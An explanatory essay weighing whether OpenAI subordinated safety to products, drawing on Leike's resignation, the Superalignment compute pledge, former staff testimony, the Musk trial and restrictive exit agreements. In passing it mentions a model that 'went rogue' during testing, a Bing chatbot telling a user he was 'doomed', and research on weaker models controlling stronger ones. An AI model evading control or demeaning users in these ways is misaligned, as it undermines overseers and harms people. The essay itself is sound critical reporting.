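# Did OpenAI put products ahead of safety after 2023?

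## Jan Leike's charge and OpenAI's first reply

On 17 May 2024 Jan Leike posted a thread on X explaining why he had resigned from OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Until that week he had co-led its research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Other former employees have since made similar charges, as have two members of the board that tried to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI disputes these charges. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the company had turned from research towards commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

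### What Leike wrote

Leike first posted only the words "I resigned", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He gave his reasons in a thread two days later, on 17 May. Computing's *OpenAI prioritising 'shiny products' over safety, says departing researcher* quotes him at length. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point. He wanted much more of the company's "bandwidth" to go into preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (how well a model resists attempts to make it misbehave), alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), confidentiality and societal impact.

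Leike also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute, or computing power. Experiments on AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, and a team without them can't test its ideas.

Leike called for the whole company to change, writing that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company", as quoted by Fast Company Middle East. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he ended by telling the remaining staff he believed they could "ship" the cultural change and was counting on them.

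Leike named no product that OpenAI had released too early and gave no figure for the missing compute. He dated the trouble with compute to "the past few months" but said safety culture had declined "over the past years". His charge therefore begins before 2023, and certainly before the boardroom crisis of that November, where people often start the story.

### From nonprofit to ChatGPT

Unlike most software companies, OpenAI owes an explanation if it puts products first, because of how it started. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they feared that a future AI might escape human control and thought a nonprofit would be more trustworthy than a profit-seeking lab such as Google's, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Large models proved very expensive, so OpenAI reorganised to raise outside money, but the nonprofit kept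 control of the new for-profit company. According to Salib's *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake, their first duty was safe AGI rather than shareholder value, and they could dismiss the chief executive.

ChatGPT put a new kind of pressure on this arrangement. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022 with modest expectations, having paid about 200 people to test it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it a "low-key research preview." After the release, demand overwhelmed one system after another, including the login page, and a research lab was now running one of the most popular products in the world.

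On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman because it had lost confidence in him as a leader, and Brockman quit the same day, Fortune (2023) reported. Investors and employees pressed for Altman's return, and he came back five days later. People with technology and business backgrounds replaced the mostly technical and academic directors who had voted him out, according to Fortune (2024). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman and then publicly regretted it, and he also lost his board seat.

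The reasons for the fight are still disputed. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, has testified that the board doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that the fight came from "interpersonal tensions" the company had failed to deal with in time, and that he saw no direct causal link to ChatGPT's success.

### The Superalignment team and its 20%

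On 5 July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike. Developers make models behave largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that existing techniques would not scale because people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They planned to solve this problem within four years by building an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then using vast amounts of compute to let it do the rest of the work.

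To back this up, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the time that this "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The amount depends on how one reads OpenAI's promise.

The phrase "to date" matters if OpenAI's chip supply grows. The numbers here are invented, but if OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, a fifth would be 20,000. If its total then grew tenfold, to a million, those 20,000 would be 2% of it. Anyone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of whatever OpenAI owned at any given time would expect 200,000.

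The phrase "over the next four years" is also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team whether this meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Using the invented numbers, the team's first-year share could be anywhere from 1,000 to 20,000 chips.

It is also unclear who was to get the compute. The announcement presented the team and the 20% as a single "effort", and most readers assumed the compute was for the team. But OpenAI also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute".

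### What the team got

About half a dozen sources familiar with Leike's team told Kahn, who covers AI for Fortune, that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but the sources said senior staff routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

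In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation reported that the team received around 1–2% of compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. Tech Brew doesn't say what total the percentage is based on, which matters for the reasons above. If it is a share of OpenAI's compute at the time, and that compute had, for example, doubled since July 2023, the team was getting the equivalent of 2–4% of the July 2023 total. That is far below 20% but not so far from 5% a year, and on the back-loaded reading OpenAI had not broken its promise by May 2024.

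So a literal breach is hard to prove. The refused requests seem like better evidence than the percentage, because they don't depend on how one reads the pledge. OpenAI had told the public that this work bore on human extinction, yet its managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. The team did publish, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. All these sources were anonymous, and they told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or equity they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements made that fear reasonable.

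The sources disagreed about when the problem began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the only person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another said the problem had been there from the start. If that person is right, the November crisis explains less than it seems to, and OpenAI never funded the large commitment it had announced.

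OpenAI addressed the pledge later, under pressure. In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked whether the company would honour it and, if not, what percentage safety research actually got. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. On 1 August, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", "as we said last july", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

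Altman's version differs from what OpenAI had said the previous July. He was right that the pledge was never for one team alone. But OpenAI had said the compute was for aligning superintelligent systems, and had described that work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. Counting all safety work towards the 20% makes the target much easier to reach. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check either version. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but gave no percentage. The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027.

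### The end of the team

After the two leaders left, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. (Campbell's testimony dated this to late 2024, but reports from May 2024 make that very unlikely.) The company described the change as integrating the work into its research teams, a process that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Responsibility for research on long-term risks passed to John Schulman, a co-founder who also ran the group that fine-tunes models after their main training.

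Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* took seriously the case for spreading safety researchers across the company, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who sit with the people building a model see it earlier and may have more influence on it than a separate group would. But a separate team has a leader whose job is to fight for its budget, and outsiders can at least ask whether the team still exists. Superalignment had lost most of its budget fights even with such a leader, so it's hard to see why scattered researchers would do better.

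### Altman and Brockman reply

Altman's first response was short and gracious. Computing reported that he thanked Leike, agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more work to do" and said the company was determined to do it. Altman and Brockman issued a longer statement on 18 May, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprinted in full.

They conceded in general terms that the future would be harder than the past, that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, and that safety work had to rise with the stakes of each new model. In OpenAI's defence, they said it had called early for international governance of AGI, had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely, and had adopted the Preparedness Framework, its published rules for testing models for catastrophic risks and deciding what safeguards they need. They also made one commitment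 that bears directly on Leike's charge about "shiny products", writing that they did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety bar and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

The defence rests on a policy that OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and correcting problems as they appear. Altman and Brockman put their trust in "empirical understanding" and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn read this as a preference for testing current models over theoretical work on future ones, though Leike's team had also planned to experiment on current models. The disagreement is more about which failures a feedback loop can catch. It corrects the failures that people notice, but the Superalignment announcement had argued that people wouldn't reliably notice them in systems much smarter than themselves. Altman and Brockman named supervision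 of such systems as a hard problem still to solve, but didn't say who would now work on it.

They also did not mention the 20%, the refused requests, the team that OpenAI had just disbanded, or Leike's long disagreement with them about priorities. Their reply is reasonable as a statement of strategy, but as an answer to Leike it leaves out most of what could be checked.

### How much weight a resignation carries

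Salib, a law professor, argued within days that the departures were themselves strong evidence that OpenAI had given up on safety. Someone who thought AI risk was deadly serious would not otherwise leave, he reasoned, because OpenAI was perhaps the best place in the world to work, with the best models and the money and talent to study them. He rejected the possibility that the team had become obsolete, because Leike and Sutskever could then easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable.

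The argument proves less than Salib wanted. Sutskever's departure is weak support for it, because he wrote on leaving that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Leike, as Fortune (2025) notes, joined Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, where he could continue similar research. He therefore gave up less than Salib assumed, and he now works for a company that gains when people distrust OpenAI. His thread could still be accurate, but these are reasons to look for corroboration. It exists for his complaint about compute, but in May 2024 there was less of it for the rest.

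### Four things to test

"Safety culture" is a vague term. Here it means the habits, incentives and procedures that decide whether an organisation acts on safety concerns when doing so takes time or money. That condition matters because almost any company would fix a safety problem if the fix took neither.

On that definition, Leike's charge contains four claims, some of which could be true and others false. One is about resources: whether safety researchers got the compute, staff and authority that their task needed and that OpenAI had promised. The treatment of critics is a separate matter, since a company can fund safety research well and still punish people who object. Leike described losing an argument with his managers, not retaliation, so evidence about how OpenAI treated critics has to come from other people and from the contracts it asked them to sign.

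Another question is whether OpenAI tested its models properly before release and held them back when the tests gave it reason to. This comes closest to testing the "shiny products" line directly, and the thread contains no example.

Leike's phrase "taken a backseat" implies that safety once had higher priority, and that change over time is the hardest part of his charge to establish. GPT-4 is one point of comparison. Brockman recalls that it finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI waited about six months before releasing it in March 2023. But in 2022, OpenAI had few customers and little revenue to lose by waiting. Some shift towards products was bound to follow ChatGPT. A company can spend more on safety every year and still fit Leike's description if the time and money it spends on products grow faster.

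## What former staff and board members have said

Few of OpenAI's critics saw the whole company. Researchers knew how managers treated their research, and directors knew what Altman told the board. Much of what they say about other parts of the company is inference.

### Kokotajlo and Saunders on the company's direction

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He wrote on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, that he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. In an interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), he said the plan as of 2022 had been for AI companies to evaluate long-term risks and commit voluntarily to how they would respond if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, which would give lawmakers a template. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill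 to regulate the most powerful models, "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan.

Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. As a governance researcher, he was well placed to see this. His belief that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since November 2023 is weaker evidence, because he said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

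William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, later on the Superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. That September he told a US Senate judiciary subcommittee that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and that he doubted it would be ready for AGI in time. Those are judgements, but someone with access could check his further claim that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

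### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its models and methods badly insufficient. He said that after a security incident a few weeks later, he had sent the memo to some board members, and human resources had given him a formal warning for doing so.

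OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had checked for sensitive material before sharing it with three outside researchers. He also says the company told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed his description of the company's security.

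Both sides agree that he took the complaint to the board and later lost his job, but no public document establishes why he lost it. Saunders's testimony makes the security complaint more believable, though the two men worked on the same team and may have had the same weaknesses in mind.

### What Altman told the board

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was one of the directors who removed Altman. On *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

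Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, gave a similar account in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played to the jury. Piedmont Exedra reported that she listed "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, and spoke of "repeated crisis events". She also said the board was hearing, second-hand, about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty.

Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Musk's lawyer made the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as quoted in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust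 on trial*.

OpenAI's main answer to the former directors is a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. This counts against describing the November crisis as a revolt over safety. But it doesn't refute Toner, because her complaint was about whether directors could rely on what the chief executive told them, which they need to do to oversee safety.

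### GPT-4 in India

Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, told the same jury that GPT-4 had gone live in India before review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft says the board's processes began in 2021 and serve as a check on powerful models before their first release.

The date of the GPT-4 test in India matters. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker investigation of April 2026, reports that the test took place in 2022 through Microsoft's Bing search engine. A complaint on Microsoft's support forum suggests it was under way by 23 November, a week before ChatGPT came out. The user wrote that a Microsoft chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed", and Fortune (2023) treated such exchanges in India as an early look at the new Bing.

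So the episode can't show that OpenAI's standards fell after ChatGPT's success. It suggests that the review process was already loose when the company had little revenue at stake. Microsoft also bears much of the blame, since by Madhyamam's summary it went ahead against OpenAI's advice. The silence of OpenAI's managers afterwards reflects worse on them than the missed review does. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that the independent directors learned of the missed review from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway. The directors had just spent six hours in a meeting where neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned it.

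### What the Musk trial decided

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or on safety. The judge had warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, the Associated Press reported in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

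Witnesses at the trial testified under oath and faced cross-examination. One exchange with Campbell addressed the central dispute. OpenAI argued, and Altman repeated on the stand, that only a for-profit structure could raise the money to build safe and powerful AI. Asked about the vast computing power needed for AI development, Campbell accepted that commercial products required it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If she is right, much of OpenAI's growth since 2022 was a choice, not a requirement of its mission. People who believe that a lab must build the most capable models to make them safe will disagree with her, and testimony could not settle that disagreement.

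David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice, but his opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts.

### Miles Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after six years. He had led policy research and then served as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and his team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI disbanded the team as he left. Its economists, who had recently become a separate group, moved under the company's new chief economist, and the other members joined other teams, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI dissolved that team too in February 2026, Platformer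 reported.

Campbell was on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The company offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. She told the jury that the mission would be difficult to achieve "without that kind of work being done".

When he left OpenAI, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He immediately added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, though people often quote it as an accusation. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready when it mattered. He still thought the gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

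Brundage left partly because he wanted independence and partly because, he said, OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. That supports Kokotajlo's complaint about publication, and it comes from someone who left on good terms, with an offer of support from the company. But the two differ on the personal consequences of raising concerns, which Brundage told colleagues people nearly always overestimate. He was a senior figure, however, and a junior researcher may have had more to fear.

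### The quarrel over GPT-2

Brundage was blunter in March 2025, when OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety. In February 2019 the company had announced GPT-2, an early language model, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages until November. In the 2025 document, OpenAI attributed this to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, which meant treating current systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant. It now expected steady progress, in which it would learn from each release what it needed to know for the next.

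Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, replied on X that none of the caution there was based on a belief that AI would advance in a sudden jump. He said OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, which is iterative deployment. He granted that an immediate release would probably have done no harm, but said nobody could have known that in advance.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He argued that if a company sees its past caution as a mistake, people who want to delay a release must show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. The dispute is relevant to Leike's claim that safety had "taken a backseat" because OpenAI uses a disputed account of its own past to justify how it releases models now, but it doesn't show that any particular release was unsafe.

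### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made the fullest case against iterative deployment in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and argued that this approach makes some failures inevitable and that their stakes rise as the models become more capable. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

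David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where operators plan slowly and build in layers of backup so that a single human mistake can't lead to disaster. AI companies don't know how to work this way, he wrote, "but other people do". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him praising his former colleagues as smart and hard-working. But he thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

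The nuclear comparison is useful for procedure, but weaker on how well developers understand their systems. Nuclear engineers understand how a reactor fails well enough to design backups for each kind of failure. AI developers often find out what a model can do by testing it, so some trial and error is hard to avoid. Robinson's point still holds for tests that can do damage, because developers can add layers of containment without predicting the model's behaviour in detail.

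OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which suggests that safety concerns could still hold up a product. But OpenAI conceded part of Robinson's case in its reply, since there would be little to tighten if the earlier precautions had been adequate.

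### How many left, and why

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. The often-repeated "nearly half" comes from these numbers. Obsolete changed it to "more than half", which they don't support. No published staff list confirms this former employee's count, which depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety and excludes people who work on the safety of current products.

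The company also grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 a year later. If OpenAI hired no replacements, Kokotajlo's group shrank from about 4% of the staff to about 1%. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" but did not give its own count.

Kokotajlo suspected that most of the people who left shared his fears, but said he couldn't speak for all of them. John Schulman, who had taken over research on long-term risks in May, left for Anthropic in August. He said a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and wrote that company leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Jeffrey Wu told Vox that the nonprofit had been "disempowered". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned in February 2026, objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

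OpenAI is not the only AI company where staff have resigned with public warnings. The head of Anthropic's safeguards research left in the same week as Hitzig, with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) covered another Anthropic resignation that September and judged that both companies were struggling to balance safety research against the race for better models as they prepared to go public. So industry-wide pressure explains some of the departures, though OpenAI lost an unusual number of senior safety staff in 2024.

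### Reasons to doubt the witnesses

People who are content with their employer rarely write essays about it, so public testimony over-represents the unhappy. Some people who leave may also hold back criticism. Obsolete suggested that a departing safety researcher who thinks OpenAI can still improve has a reason to stay polite, because a harsh exit would discourage other careful people from joining. That would make Brundage's mild farewell weak evidence that all was well. But the same reasoning could turn any friendly statement into a hidden complaint, so it deserves little weight without other evidence.

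Several of these former staff joined or founded competitors, which gives them a reason to criticize OpenAI. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Former employees who still hold equity in OpenAI have the opposite incentive, because they lose money if their criticism damages the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he believed refusing would cost him his equity, so it is hard to call him self-interested. Confidentiality also limits what former staff can reveal. That may explain why so much of their testimony is general, but readers still can't check claims that have no details.

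Musk had the most obvious interest in the case. He owns xAI, a rival for-profit company, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported OpenAI's argument that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. Musk's lawyers also chose which former staff to call. Campbell was hardly a partisan for him, though, since she conceded under cross-examination that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. Her concession doesn't show whether OpenAI's own standards fell, but it weakens any suggestion that the company is uniquely careless.

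### Those who stayed, and outside sceptics

Several of OpenAI's witnesses disputed that the company had given up its safety commitments for profit, according to Miller's *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (2026). One was Achiam, by then OpenAI's "chief futurist", who testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety. Current employees can see current practice, which most former employees can't, but they depend on the company for their pay. In November 2023 more than 700 of the 770 employees, including Brundage, signed the letter calling for Altman's return. At least one signatory later told Obsolete that they had changed their mind.

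Other defenders doubt that AGI is an urgent danger. According to Goldman's 2024 article, the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think that the fear of human extinction is overhyped and that AGI is still decades away. On their view, losing a dozen AGI safety specialists would matter little. Progress over the past two years has made their timeline much harder to defend. Even in 2024, this was an odd defence of OpenAI, which had told the public that the danger was real and might come within the decade.

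Writers on LessWrong and in the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, mostly believed the people who had left OpenAI but disagreed about what to do. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, to stop listing OpenAI jobs. He argued that the company had behaved so badly that recruits should not expect its safety roles to be what they seemed. The charity kept listing safety and security roles because it thought good people in them might do a lot of good. If OpenAI's leaders listen to such staff, a boycott keeps out the people best able to change the company. If they don't, new recruits mainly make it look more respectable. The refused compute requests support Arnold's position, but the shelved Astra launch supports the charity's.

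### Two books and "The OpenAI Files"

Two books published in May 2025 added evidence. Hagey interviewed more than 250 people for *The Optimist*, including Altman. Besides the India episode, she reports that in late 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three contentious GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* draws on interviews with about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. The company declined to cooperate. Hao is harder on the safety camp than most critics are. She argues that its fear of AGI helped justify the race to build it, and she gives much of her attention to existing harms, such as the treatment of low-paid Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text.

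Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files" in June 2025. It is mainly a compilation of press reports, public statements and legal documents on OpenAI's leadership, restructuring and safety practices. It makes these easier to find but adds few new witnesses.

These works overlap more than their number suggests. Hagey told the story of GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers before Murati swore to it. Sutskever's memos to the board, which featured in the New Yorker investigation, also relied heavily on Murati. He said in a 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in one memo came from her. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger widely read on LessWrong, treated the New Yorker's account of the memos as confirmation of what the old board had known. The account does confirm that the memos existed and that senior people distrusted Altman.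 But the memos, the book, the magazine article and the deposition are not four independent pieces of evidence of his dishonesty, because they all rely in large part on Murati.

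## Exit agreements, whistleblowers and the right to criticise

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Some of its best-known critics could speak only because they had refused to sign or the company later released them from the promise. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his thread.

### How the exit agreement worked

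OpenAI staff often receive most of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. Under the incorporation documents of the company that holds the equity, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested equity, which employees of technology start-ups usually assume is as safe as salary they have already received. A general release is normally a waiver of legal claims against the employer, so even a careful reader of those documents might have expected a routine form.

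The contract that OpenAI sent was much broader. It included a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it, and that former employees who violated it could lose their equity. Employers often buy such promises with severance pay, but OpenAI offered only what the employee had already earned.

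Piper's second article, which Vox published on 22 May with many of the documents, described how the company pressed people to sign. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, not 60. One employee asked for another two weeks to review it, and a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

Another former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead said it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional share sales that the company organises. These sales were the main way to turn equity into money because OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI sole discretion over who could take part in them, and also let it cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

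### Kokotajlo refuses

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, had nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says this was 85% of his family's net worth, which would leave the family roughly $350,000 in other assets.

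If Kokotajlo signed, he would keep his $2 million stake but could never publicly criticise OpenAI or explain why he wasn't doing so. He refused, which left him free to speak, but the contract then allowed OpenAI to take the stake after the 60 days. He assumed he had lost the money, but OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

His choice also brought the terms to light, because people who had signed couldn't tell reporters that the agreement existed. Before May 2024, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was content or had been silenced, so the small number of public complaints in those years is poor evidence that staff were happy with OpenAI's safety work.

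### What Altman knew

Altman apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The signatures make this hard to accept in full. Altman signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, signed a letter telling a departing employee about the 60-day rule. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. He was still signing such agreements on 29 April 2024, when, by Kwon's rough dating, the company already knew about the problem. OpenAI did not answer when Vox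 asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his statement.

The chief executive may have signed the documents without reading this clause, and his lawyers may not have pointed it out. But the threat wasn't confined to one form, because OpenAI's representatives also repeated it by email to people who asked for more time. Either several senior executives knew how the company treated people who left, or they signed the contracts governing most of their employees' pay without finding out. The second possibility is more innocent, but it's still a bad sign in a company that asks the public to trust its internal controls.

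### The release, and what the contracts prove

On 22 May OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and releasing former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause binds the company as well as the employee. Piper later wrote that the only people she knew of who had signed since 2019 and not received a release were those with mutual agreements. She included Ilya Sutskever among them, which makes his friendly words about OpenAI when he left a little harder to interpret.

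OpenAI also said that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. No known case contradicts this, but most of the former employees had signed, so OpenAI had no need to carry out the threat against them. When Vox asked about tender offers, OpenAI replied that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but it didn't address people who refused to sign. CNBC reported in June that the company had changed its rules to treat current and former staff alike in these sales.

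These contracts are stronger evidence than most of the testimony about OpenAI, because they are its own documents and its executives signed them. They prove that OpenAI restrained criticism for about five years, but not that any product was unsafe. Nobody can know how many of the departing employees who signed had something serious to report. OpenAI adopted the provision in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it isn't a change made after 2023, and the commercial pressure that followed ChatGPT can't explain it.

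### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them because it protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet covered by any law.

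They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested equity.
- It would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- It would support open criticism and let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protected trade secrets.
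- It would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees and to its new Safety and Security Committee, through which the board oversees safety decisions. OpenAI had already removed the clause from its standard contracts, which met much of the first request. The hotline only partly met the second, because the company ran it and it didn't send reports to any outside body.

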